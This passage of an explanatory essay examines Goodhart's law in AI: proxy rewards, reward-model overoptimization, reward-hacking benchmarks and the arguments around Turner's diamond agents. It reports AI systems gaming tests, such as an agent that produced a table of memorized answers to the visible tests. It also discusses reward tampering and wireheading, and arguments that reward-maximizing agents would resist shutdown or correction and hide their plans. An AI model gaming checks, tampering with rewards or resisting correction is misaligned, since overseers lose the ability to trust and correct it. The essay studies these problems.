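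In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski (2019) withdraws an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats the regressional variant, and argues against Armstrong's broader claim. Demski questions why an average of several slightly wrong utility functions should be safe to optimize if a single one is dangerous. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimization pressure, but it could still fail eventually.

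Bayesian reasoning removes predictable disappointment only if the prior is right. Guarantees for Bayesian methods often assume *realizability*, which means that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski thinks this is unrealistic, because the agent is a small part of the world, and the world is far more complicated than any model the agent could hold. There may not even be a single true utility function that captures what people want.

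Demski puts more trust in *calibration*, which means learning from one's record of over- and underestimates. Suppose a system finds that the options it rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would mark down all such ratings, even if none of its hypotheses explained the pattern. But calibration needs a record, and extreme cases have little or none.

Demski also argues that the true goal can be among a system's hypotheses and still be outweighed. Suppose a system assigns 40% probability to the true utility function and 60% to a wrong one. One action scores 8 on the true function and 4 on the wrong one, for a weighted average of 5.6. Another scores 0 on the true function and 10 on the wrong one, for an average of 6. The system picks the second action despite its score of 0 on the true function. Demski points out that the true function is not guaranteed any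 influence on the choice unless its weight is above one half, although plausible candidates will usually agree about a good deal.

Armstrong agreed, in a comment, that realizability is necessary. He defines the right utility function as whatever a specified process constructs from the evidence about human preferences, so it belongs to the set by definition. The difficulty remains, because the process could construct the wrong thing. He has a stronger answer to the outvoting problem, which he says arises only if the true utility is roughly proportional to resources. If people would regard the loss of something essential as a catastrophe, the true function should give that outcome a very low score. Changing the 0 in the example to −100 lowers the second action's average to −34, and the system chooses the first.

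Another commenter suggested that the system should ask people whenever plausible utility functions conflict, because the answer is valuable if even one of them gives a plan a very low score. Demski replied that no system should spend unlimited resources on getting answers. At some point it will stop asking and maximize only the average of the remaining utility functions, and the highest-scoring plans may then be strange ones that a few of those functions score as terrible.

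Armstrong's later essay, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, compares the weighted average with a more cautious rule that judges each action by its lowest score on any candidate function. He argues that the cautious rule can give up enormous value for a tiny improvement in the worst score, and that any good reason for caution can be built into the average instead. But he concedes that if an AI's possible goals include only economic output and human survival, no weighting of the two will make it care about happiness.

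*AISC team report* agrees with Armstrong that an agent whose probabilities captured everything it could know would suffer no predictable disappointment. It agrees with Demski about real agents, which have only an estimate of those probabilities, and that estimate is itself a proxy. The team calls this a second level of Goodhart's law and doubts that further layers of uncertainty would help, because the first estimate should already contain everything the agent knows.

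Developers of language models now face a practical version of this problem. They often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. To guard against errors, some use several reward models and lower the score of an answer when the models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such methods are versions of one rule. If the reward has a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the cautious reward is

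*μ* − *σ*² / 2*β*,

where a smaller *β* means more caution. After the Bayesian correction, A has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5, and B has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.2. With *β* = 1, the rule gives 1.25 for A and 1.5 for B, which widens B's lead. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty when a system generates several answers and has to pick one.

Bayesian reasoning does not require this caution. Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule from Bayesian assumptions that adds *σ*² / 2*β* where the cautious rule subtracts it, so uncertain answers score higher. The cautious rule comes from imagining an adversary who can make the rewards worse than expected. They stress that the penalty is only as reliable as the estimate of uncertainty, and note that several reward models can share the same faults. If all the models overrate long answers, they will give similarly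 high scores to a long, bad answer, and the penalty will be small where it should be large. This is an instance of Demski's point about realizability, since disagreement among hypotheses can't reveal an error they all share.

### Proxy failure as a mistaken causal model

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* gives the incompetence thesis its strongest technical support by treating every Goodhart failure as a mistake about causes. Its three main variables are the *intervention*, which the agent controls; the *target*, which it wants to improve; and the *measure*, through which it observes the target. An agent that knew everything relevant about how these affect one another could, in principle, work out which intervention has the best expected result. Mateusz concludes that Goodhart failures can come only from ignorance or limits on computation.

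The agent can be wrong about which things affect which. Medical researchers developed drugs against the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom. The agent can also identify the right causes but be wrong about how they affect the outcome. Doctors used to advise keeping small children away from allergens, but this made allergies more likely, because a child's immune system needs exposure to learn which foods are safe. Or the agent can misjudge how likely chance events are, as planners do when they underestimate how often very severe accidents happen.

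Mateusz also classifies failures by when the belief went wrong. In a *learning failure*, the causal model was already wrong when the agent learned it. In a *transfer failure*, the model was right when learned but out of date by the time the agent acted, perhaps because the environment had changed or somebody was working against the agent. Mateusz adds *non-interference failures*, in which the agent's own action seems to break the model. Strictly, Mateusz says, an intervention cannot change a causal model that includes everything relevant, so a model that seems to break must have been incomplete. The planner whose windmills slowed the wind had left that effect out of the model.

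Three of the four variants fit well. Causal failures are mistakes about structure, extremal failures are mistakes about function, and adversarial failures arise because conditions differ between learning and acting. The regressional variant fits less well. Mateusz explains it by a direct path from the intervention to the measure that bypasses the target. That describes a student who learns test-taking tricks, but not options A and B. Their errors existed before anyone chose, and choosing A does not change its score. A Bayesian can know the whole causal model, including the exact distribution of the errors, and still pick the worse option 45% of the time.

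Ignorance does not always amount to incompetence either. Mateusz counts a result as a Goodhart failure if it falls short of what the agent expected and the agent then sees that it should have acted differently. An agent can reach that conclusion in hindsight even if it made the best possible use of its evidence. A transfer failure may likewise follow a change that nobody could have foreseen. A failure supports the incompetence thesis only if a more able agent would have done better in the same position.

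### What remains when the beliefs are good

By that test, causal failures are errors of belief. So are most extremal failures, because a careful reasoner would be wary of untested extremes even without knowing what was wrong with them. Regressional and adversarial failures are only partly errors of belief. Expecting 3 from option A is a mistake, and so is taking the same road every day when an enemy has a mine. But the Bayesian can still pick the worse option, and the driver who chooses a road by coin toss can still hit the mine, however carefully they think.

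Measuring A and B perfectly before choosing would raise the average result from 1.6 to about 1.89, a gain almost three times as large as the 0.1 that came from better reasoning. A defender of the incompetence thesis can attribute this remaining loss to weak perception, provided that better measurement is possible. If it isn't, the loss is bad luck, and a more able system would suffer it too.

The hardest case is when part of the goal is missing from all of the agent's hypotheses. In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth observes that even a whole set of proxies can miss features that matter if nobody can measure them. An agent that cares about the true goal has some protection, because it can suspect that its list of what matters is incomplete and hold back from changing things. It doesn't have to know what is missing, but it does have to treat its list as a guess about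 the true goal.

Mateusz's argument likewise applies to an agent that wants to improve the target. It covers the officials in Hanoi, who left the rat farms out of their causal model, but not the farmers, who were never trying to reduce the number of rats.

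## When greater skill makes the outcome worse

The rat farmers suggest a way to tell incompetence from proxy failure: make a system more skilled while keeping its internal goal fixed, and see how the intended result changes. If the result improves, a lack of skill was at least part of the problem, but if it gets worse, the system was competently pursuing something else. In the three cold bedrooms, a stronger heater either helped or made no difference, whereas more skilled rat farmers would have made matters worse.

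### Ten units to divide

Suppose an agent divides ten units of some resource between two uses, *x* and *y*. The intended goal is to maximize √*x* + √*y*. Because of the square roots, each extra unit in a use adds less than the one before, so the best split puts some units in each. But the agent's internal goal is to maximize √*x* alone, perhaps because nobody could measure *y*. It starts with 2 units in *x* and 8 in *y*, and the more skilled it is, the more units it can move.

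| Units moved | *x* | *y* | Proxy, √*x* | True value, √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An agent that can move only three units reaches the best possible division, even though its goal doesn't include *y*. An agent that can move six cancels the gain from the first three, and one that can move all eight makes the outcome much worse than it was at the start. The proxy rises with every move. Because the outcome also improves over the first three moves, someone who saw only those could reasonably have asked for a more powerful agent.

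The effect of greater skill depends on which skill improves. Suppose the agent loses half of every unit it moves. If it moves all eight, it ends with 6 units in *x* and none in *y*, for a true value of 2.45. Eliminating this waste would raise the true value to 3.16, even though the goal would still be wrong. So an agent can both be incompetent and have the wrong goal, and someone who improved only its efficiency would not discover the wrong goal.

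### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove general results about cases like this one. In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. People's utility rises with every feature, but the features share limited resources, so people can't have a lot of everything. Each feature also has a lowest possible value. A human gives a robot a proxy that depends on some but not all of the features. The robot then moves through the possible states, raising the proxy towards its highest attainable value.

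If this process converges, every feature omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum, which is why *y* ends at zero. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further, use the freed resources on something in the proxy, and score higher.

Driving the omitted features to their minimum can be a disaster, and the main theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee it. The first is *compactness*, which roughly means that, for any level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either requires more resources than are available or falls below that level. The second is that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If both hold, then for any level of utility, however low, maximizing the proxy eventually brings people to that level or below it, whatever route the robot follows. This does not happen in the ten-unit example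 because *y* cannot go below zero, so the true value never drops below 3.16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Its designers want to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. Shifting resources evenly towards the proxy raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5, and then lowers it to about 14 if diversity and well-being can fall to zero. They found the same eventual decline for every pair of features they put in the proxy. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), lists whether the model fits existing systems among the reviewers' concerns.

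One remedy is to change the proxy as the agent works. When *x* is 2 and *y* is 8, a little more *x* adds twice as much value as the same amount of *y*, so √*x* is a good proxy. When both are 5, they matter equally, and somebody should stop the agent or give it a new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot which wastes nothing will improve matters near its starting point if its proxy contains the features that currently matter most. The robot must also be slow enough for people to react. A faster robot with the same goal could go past 5 and 5 before anyone intervened, so greater speed can also make the outcome worse. Neth objects that this remedy requires people to know how much each feature matters at every stage, although they used a proxy because such things are hard to measure.

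### When maximizing a proxy is still worthwhile

Neth also thinks compactness is the wrong condition. In Neth's example, the true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, both variables must be nonnegative, and the constraint is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. Maximizing the proxy leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. The true value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the harmful one from the helpful one. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a floor, although a proxy can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

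Neth instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The ten-unit example meets the condition because the agent started from a value of 4.24, and no division with *y* = 0 is worth more than 3.16. If the agent had started with 1 unit in each use and 8 idle, the example would not meet the condition. The starting value would have been 2, so maximizing √*x* would have been an improvement.

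The agent that ends at (10, 0) loses 1.31 compared with the best division and 1.08 compared with leaving everything alone. Neth points out that if people could find and maximize the true goal at a loss of less than 1.31, they should do so. If they can't, the proxy may still be better than nothing, provided that they stop in time. But Neth's results concern where the process ends, not how soon the harm begins, and it may be hard to notice that true value is falling or to tell whether the proxy is responsible.

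A proxy can also fail when it includes every feature people value but trades them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant where an agent tracks both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights and on what the budget allows, the agent may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

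The size of the mistake matters too. If the ten-unit agent maximized √*x* + 0.9√*y*, it would choose a nearly even split and lose less than 0.01. With a weight of 0.5 on √*y*, it would choose (8, 2), which is worth exactly as much as its starting allocation.

An agent that misjudges only one outcome can do more harm as it becomes more skilled. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that sets two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. The agent agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1. If it chose at random, the average value to people would be 0.5. If it were skilled enough always to get what it valued most, the trains would collide every time. They prove that such proxies exist even under very strict limits on how often agent and human may disagree. They stress that this does not make such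 proxies likely, and that the function they construct for one of their proofs is not natural.

### Weak and strong Goodhart effects

Another approach is to treat the gap between proxy and goal as random error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* the error. They ask what happens to *G* as one selects only candidates with higher and higher *M*. The Goodhart effect is *weak* if further selection becomes useless for the goal and *strong* if it becomes harmful.

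The answer depends largely on the *tail* of the error, which describes how quickly very large errors become rare. Suppose that *G* lies between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it. To score at least 10, a candidate needs an error of at least 9 if *G* = 1 and at least 10 if *G* = 0.

- If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best candidate is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as the worst. Raising the bar makes this advantage greater still.
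- If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best candidate is 2.7 times as likely to pass, and the ratio is the same however high the bar. Selection stops improving *G* but does not reduce it, which is a weak effect.
- If the chance of an error larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*³, the best candidate is only 1.37 times as likely to pass. With the bar at 100 the ratio is 1.03, so the winners are close to a random sample.

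In the last case, a type of heavy tail called a power law, the average *G* of the winners rises under moderate selection and then falls back to the population average. This fall is a strong Goodhart effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, for some heavy-tailed errors, even a measure with a 0.99 correlation to the goal becomes risky when selecting less than the top 14%. This threshold varies widely, and when the goal also has a heavy tail, the risk can begin only under much stronger selection.

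Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "strong" only for cases where *G* falls to its minimum. They add a *benign* effect, in which *M* and *G* stop being correlated among the top scorers, as Goodhart's original remark would suggest, but *G* keeps rising, so people still get more of what they want. This happens when goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error.

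Most of these results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is rarely realistic. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an example in which the error depends on the true value. True values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with variance 4, and everyone else's score is exactly right. The errors average zero and have light tails, but as the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected candidates tends to 0. An excellent candidate can reach an extreme score only if its true value is equally extreme, which is much rarer than a mediocre candidate having a large error.

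A lighter tail isn't always safer, either. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where large errors occur with low values of the goal, and a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit. We can therefore predict the outcome from the shape of the tail only if we also know how the errors relate to the goal.

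### An argument for limiting optimization

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw on this mathematics to argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting the size of models. They argue that a trained system never fully satisfies its specified objective, because its data, computing power and capacity are finite, and that the objective never fully captures what the developers want. Some discrepancy between the system and the intended goal is therefore inevitable, and under strong optimization it may produce a strong Goodhart effect. Nobody can predict the point at which more optimization starts to make the outcome worse, because that would require measuring the tail of the discrepancy, which is impossible when nobody can write down the intended goal.

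It is hard to dispute that the proxy will differ from the goal. The claim that a strong Goodhart effect is a "plausible default" is weaker. Maier and colleagues say that avoiding a strong effect requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, but the mathematical results they rely on don't require this. In the exponential example, the error has a tail and the goal has none, yet the effect is only weak. When goal and error are both normal, the effect can be benign. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover particular families of distributions. They expect a strong effect because a proxy for complicated human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, and the discrepancy could grow along any of them. That makes a heavy tail possible but doesn't show that the error has one.

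The little direct evidence points the other way. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This is only mildly reassuring because both models were small, no search can cover every possible text, and errors that depend on the goal can do harm even when the tails are light.

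A limit is also hard to choose when nobody knows where the harm begins. It might stop the ten-unit agent after one move, when the agent was still doing good, or after seven, when the harm was already done. The argument gives developers a good reason to pause and check the results against something other than the proxy, but they can't use it to work out where the limit should be.

### What happened when researchers turned up the pressure

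In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized language models against a proxy reward model and scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimization the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as *overoptimization*.

Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score follows the curve

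*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The curve peaks where log *d* = *α*/*β* − 1. By the time *d* is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, the whole gain has gone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

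Part of this experiment is a fairly clean case of raising skill while holding the goal fixed. In *best-of-n* sampling, a system writes *n* answers and submits the one with the highest proxy score. Raising *n* makes the system better at finding answers with high proxy scores without changing what it selects for, and past a certain point the gold score declined. Reinforcement learning gives less certain evidence, because training can change a model's internal goal as well as its skill.

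Model size made less difference. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models performed better overall and gained less from optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, and the gold score peaked at about the same distance. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in such reward models depend on the quality of the answers, since light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not produce overoptimization. They note that heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models could also explain the overoptimization.

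### Reward hacking in more capable models

Later studies have mostly examined *reward hacking*, which is scoring well on the specified objective in ways that defeat the intended goal. Several found less of it in more capable models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives agents tasks to complete with software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% and 86.2% of tasks and never used an exploit. GPT-4o succeeded on 79.5% and used exploits in 0.9% of cases. The highest exploit rate was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems, also found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 fit the pattern less closely, and hacked more often on problems with ambiguous instructions.

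These comparisons do not hold the goal fixed. A newer model differs from an older one in its training as well as its skill, and developers may have trained it specifically not to cheat. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a proper test by comparing models of different sizes under the same reward. Larger models hacked less, and so did models trained with the better of two reward designs. Combining the two reduced hacking more than either did alone, but a model with 32 billion parameters, trained with the better reward and clean data, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

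Some of what researchers count as reward hacking may be ordinary incompetence. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as each command of a database. Hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the specification required. Almost every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, and Zhao and colleagues count any lower score on the hidden tests as reward hacking. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models.

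But an honest programmer who builds each part correctly and then fails to make the parts work together would produce the same gap. More skill would fix this problem, as expected under the incompetence thesis. An honest mistake of this kind does not explain the work of one agent, which was asked for a compiler and produced a 2,900-line table of memorized answers to the visible tests. If the overall gap combines both kinds of failure, it can shrink as skill increases even if the deliberate cheating does not.

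When Zhao and colleagues let the agents keep revising their programs, the gap did not reliably shrink either, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. Longer programs also tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length, although length was only a rough predictor.

Greater difficulty can increase or reduce hacking. In the text-based games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested cheated more as the games became harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to hack in training also hacked on other programming problems, but less on the harder set, apparently because cheating there was harder. Both findings make sense if the honest solution and the cheat each require some skill. A model that can manage only the cheat will cheat, and one that can manage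 neither will fail. Extra skill may then increase hacking if it makes the cheat possible before the honest solution, and reduce it once the honest solution becomes easy. *EvilGenie* leaves open the possibility that newer models hack as much as before, but on harder tasks than the benchmark contains.

### The designer's incompetence

As a prediction, the incompetence thesis fails for the ten-unit agent and for best-of-*n* sampling. In both cases, the system gets better at reaching the same internal goal, and the intended result eventually gets worse. The thesis still fails despite the studies of reward hacking, because more capable models can tend to hack less even if greater skill does harm in many individual cases. Those studies are evidence against the opposite generalization, that more capable systems always exploit their proxies more.

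A defender can reply that the designer was the incompetent one in these cases, since whoever told the agent to maximize √*x* should have included *y*. This is a fair description of some failures, and the rat bounty may be one of them. A more careful programmer might also have tested the database commands together.

A designer's lack of skill does not explain every case. If nobody can measure *y*, a more able designer would also have had to leave it out. They might even be right to use √*x*, knowing that it works for the first three units. A more powerful measuring instrument does not always give a better objective either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one genuine and one written to exploit the scoring. The models scored the genuine answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller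 ones in most categories.

Even where the designer is to blame, the reply abandons the claim that the system was incompetent, since the agent that moved all eight units was very good at reaching its own goal. One could count designer and agent as a single controller and call that controller incompetent, but upgrading the agent would make the controller do its job worse. To improve the result, somebody would have to change the objective or stop the agent after three moves.

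## Wanting a thing and wanting a high measurement of it

The agent that moved all eight units wanted only a high value of √*x*. Other agents pursue a measure because they take it as a guide to something else. The two kinds can behave identically for a long time, but if the measure turns out to be a poor guide, only the second kind has made a mistake.

### Two agents looking for diamonds

Imagine two agents with the same *world model*, which predicts what will happen if they carry out a plan. They also share a judge, a good but imperfect program that reads a plan and estimates how many diamonds it will produce. The first agent wants diamonds and uses the judge as a guide, while the second wants the judge to give a high score. Each can choose from three plans.

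| Plan | Judge's score | Diamonds produced |
|---|---|---|
| Dig out a known seam | 100 | 100 |
| Build a better diamond press | 120 | 115 |
| Coat quartz so that it passes the judge's checks | 5,000 | 0 |

Both agents submit all three plans to the judge, and the quartz plan scores highest. Both then consult the world model, which predicts that this plan will produce a vault full of quartz. The diamond agent concludes that the judge is wrong about the plan, rejects it and builds the press. It may also start to distrust the judge's scores for any plan that involves coatings. The score agent has the same prediction, but it cares only that the judge will award 5,000 points, so it coats the quartz. Both agents know the same things, so ignorance cannot explain why the score agent ends up with worthless stones.

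Suppose the quartz fools the world model as well. Both agents coat the quartz, and an observer cannot tell the agents apart. The diamond agent has made a mistake by its own standard, and better perception would have prevented it, so it counts as incompetence. The score agent has succeeded. If a jeweller later tests the stones, the diamond agent has a reason to repair the judge, while the score agent has a reason to leave it alone.

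The two agents would also search differently. Suppose one plan in a million fools the judge. An agent that considers five plans has a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding such a plan, but one that considers ten million should expect to find about ten. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it will probably carry out one that fools the judge, which is an extreme form of the optimizer's curse. The diamond agent can foresee this, so it has reason to consider fewer plans or to check the winner in some other way, while the score agent has reason to search as widely as it can.

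### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, built an argument on this contrast in 2022. In outline it runs:

1. An agent that aims at high evaluations looks for the plans that its evaluator rates most highly.
2. Any evaluator that people are likely to build makes errors, and among a vast number of possible plans, some will exploit those errors and outscore every honest plan.
3. A capable agent of this kind will therefore search for inputs that fool the evaluator, whatever the evaluator was meant to measure.
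4. An agent that wants the thing itself gets less of it when something fools its own judgement, so it has reason to avoid such searches.
5. Arguments that assume the first kind of agent therefore do not carry over to the second.

Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her child to do well at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first the results are the same. But if the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously favours any plan that involves the gym, a child who cares about her judgment will learn to spend time there, while a child who cares about working hard will keep studying.

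The evaluator in this argument can be a calculation in the agent's head, such as an estimate of what Einstein would think of a plan, as well as a device that the agent could break into. The argument is about the goal that the agent has after training, not about whether people graded it during training. A child whose parents praise effort may grow up wanting to work hard rather than wanting praise.

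Turner thinks an agent needs more than a desire for diamonds. An agent that mechanically scored every possible plan and carried out the highest-scoring one would choose the quartz even if it wanted diamonds. Step 4 also requires the ability to predict where its own thinking will lead. Searching too widely is therefore a form of incompetence in a diamond agent, and a more skilled agent should avoid it.

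### How an agent comes to want diamonds

Critics asked how anyone would produce the diamond agent. Suppose its trainers reward it for making diamonds but sometimes mistake photographs of diamonds for real ones. The agent may come to value photographs, or clear stones in general, and later fill the vault with quartz without having to fool an internal judge. The trainers could prevent this only by judging accurately, so a good judge is still needed, but in the agent's training rather than in its goal. One critic imagined a child who learns to value difficulty instead of hard work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

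Turner answers that a judge used in this way does not have to withstand every plan the finished agent could think of, and that the values it instils do not have to be exact. Someone who likes sweets has thousands of small habits connected with them, and would still like sweets after losing a few.

This is a good answer when the error is small, but a poor one when the agent has learned to want something else. The ten-unit agent lost almost nothing when its goal slightly undervalued *y*, but a lot when its goal left *y* out. An agent that values photographs of diamonds is more like the second case. Better perception will not correct its goal, because the agent can already see that they are photographs.

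### A judge that is harder to fool

Another reply is to improve the judge. A judge that sees only a finished plan, such as a DNA sequence to release into a pond, has little chance of working out what the plan is for. A better judge could also examine the reasoning behind the plan, refuse to score what it did not understand, and favour plans that first made the judge wiser. Such a judge would not have to be perfect, because the score agent will build the diamond press as long as no dishonest plan it can find scores more than 120.

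Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge that is secure against an agent of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the judge is somewhat smarter. Contrary to a common assumption, Turner argues, checking a plan is not easier than inventing one when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to exploit it. Turner also considers it wasteful to build a system in which one part tries to trick another.

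In one long exchange, a critic and a defender of Turner's position agreed that neither design was obviously better, although the defender still preferred an agent that wants the thing itself. The reply shows that a score agent could behave well under a good enough judge. But improving the judge would give the diamond agent a better instrument, while the score agent would have to look harder for a plan that worked.

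### Strong selection on an imperfect value

The hardest objection for Turner to answer is that the diamond agent itself has the same problem. If it discovers a process that uses less energy but leaves impurities in the stones, it has to judge how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. An agent that keeps looking for methods that use less energy will keep finding such borderline cases, so it is in effect searching for weak points in its own concept of a diamond.

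Turner answered that values guide a search and are not a quantity for the search to maximize. People usually consider two or three plans, not all possible ones, and an agent that cares about diamonds will be careful with changes that might corrupt its idea of them. Turner sketched a program that proposes five changes to its plan at a time and accepts one if it is expected to lead to more diamonds. A critic objected that this program also picks whatever its internal evaluator scores highly. Turner replied that an agent rewarded in the past for making diamonds would propose different plans from one rewarded for high scores. The first tends to think of ways to make diamonds, while the second might think of studying the judge.

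Another commenter pointed out that people reason in roughly the way Turner describes and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas may be more common than the essays had assumed, but attributed most such cases to other people spreading ideas designed to persuade.

Turner's answers do not address the objection that the agent may understand "diamonds" differently from the programmer. A plan that exploits this difference would look like a loophole to the programmer. The agent would have no reason to avoid the plan, because by its own standard the plan is a clever method and contains no error.

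Turner's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than step 5 may suggest. An agent that wants a thing has no motive to fool itself about that thing, so we cannot assume that it will search for every flaw in its own judgement. But some arguments about proxies do not depend on this assumption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features requires only that the agent want some but not all of what people want, and it applies whether or not anyone fools a judge.

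### Seizing the reward

An agent might also raise its score by taking over the process that produces the score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *reward tampering*. It includes rewriting the program that computes the reward and corrupting the program's inputs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the older name, *wireheading*, and treats it as a special kind of reward hacking. Most reward hacking exploits a reward that describes the task badly, so a better description would help, but it would not stop an agent that controls the reward signal.

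*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the quantities involved. Let *u\**(*s*) be the true utility of a state *s*. A principal observes the state and gives the reward *ř* = *u\**(*s*), but the agent receives only

*r* = *d*<sub>*s*</sub>(*ř*),

where *d*<sub>*s*</sub> describes any distortion of the signal in that state. Suppose a chess judge gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent has rigged its sensor always to report 1, then *r* = 1 even when it loses. For an agent that wants a high *r*, this is as good as winning every game, but for one that wants a high *u\**, it achieves nothing.

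The main example of Everitt and colleagues also uses diamonds. An agent pushes objects around a grid that holds one diamond and three rocks, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose it can also edit the program that computes its reward, so that rocks add to the reward. Without tampering, the best it can do is 1 per step. If it edits the program and pushes everything into the goal area, it will receive 4 per step, so an agent that maximizes the reward it receives will do this. An agent that judges every plan by its *current* reward function will score the same plan at 1 − 3 = −2 and reject it.

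*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) draws the same contrast more generally. Agents that judge the future by whatever utility function they will have by then favor changing to one that is easier to satisfy, while agents that use their present function and understand the consequences resist such a change. A third type uses its present function but fails to predict that changing itself will change what it does later. This makes it indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself through incompetence even though its goal is sound.

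*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an agent fully committed to maximizing reward would rationally tamper with its reward signal. It would also have reason to stop people from switching it off, and to hide its plans until they could succeed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had warned that an agent that finds an easy way to hack its reward "won't be inclined to stop". These conclusions follow if the agent's internal goal is the reward signal, in which case greater skill makes tampering more likely.

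Whether training produces such agents is disputed. Turner thinks that reward shapes a network's habits but doesn't normally become its goal. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who thinks that reward is the goal for a broad range of learning algorithms. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, partly because language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

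An agent that judges plans by its current reward function will not tamper with that function to get an easier score, but it may also resist correction. If its reward function is like a dial set to 16, the agent has reason to stop anyone from turning the dial to 20. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such updates as tampering too. De Font Reaulx proposes that an agent instead treat reward as evidence about value. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without having to eat it and feel disappointed. Similarly, an agent that treats reward as evidence could stop trusting a reward after learning how it had gone wrong.

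### A forgotten reason

People can forget what a measure was for. Suppose a man with a weak heart decides to walk 10,000 steps a day because his doctor advised him to exercise. Ten years later he still keeps to the target but no longer remembers why. He notices that his step counter also registers steps when he drives over cobblestones, so on lazy evenings he takes the cobbled route home to reach the target.

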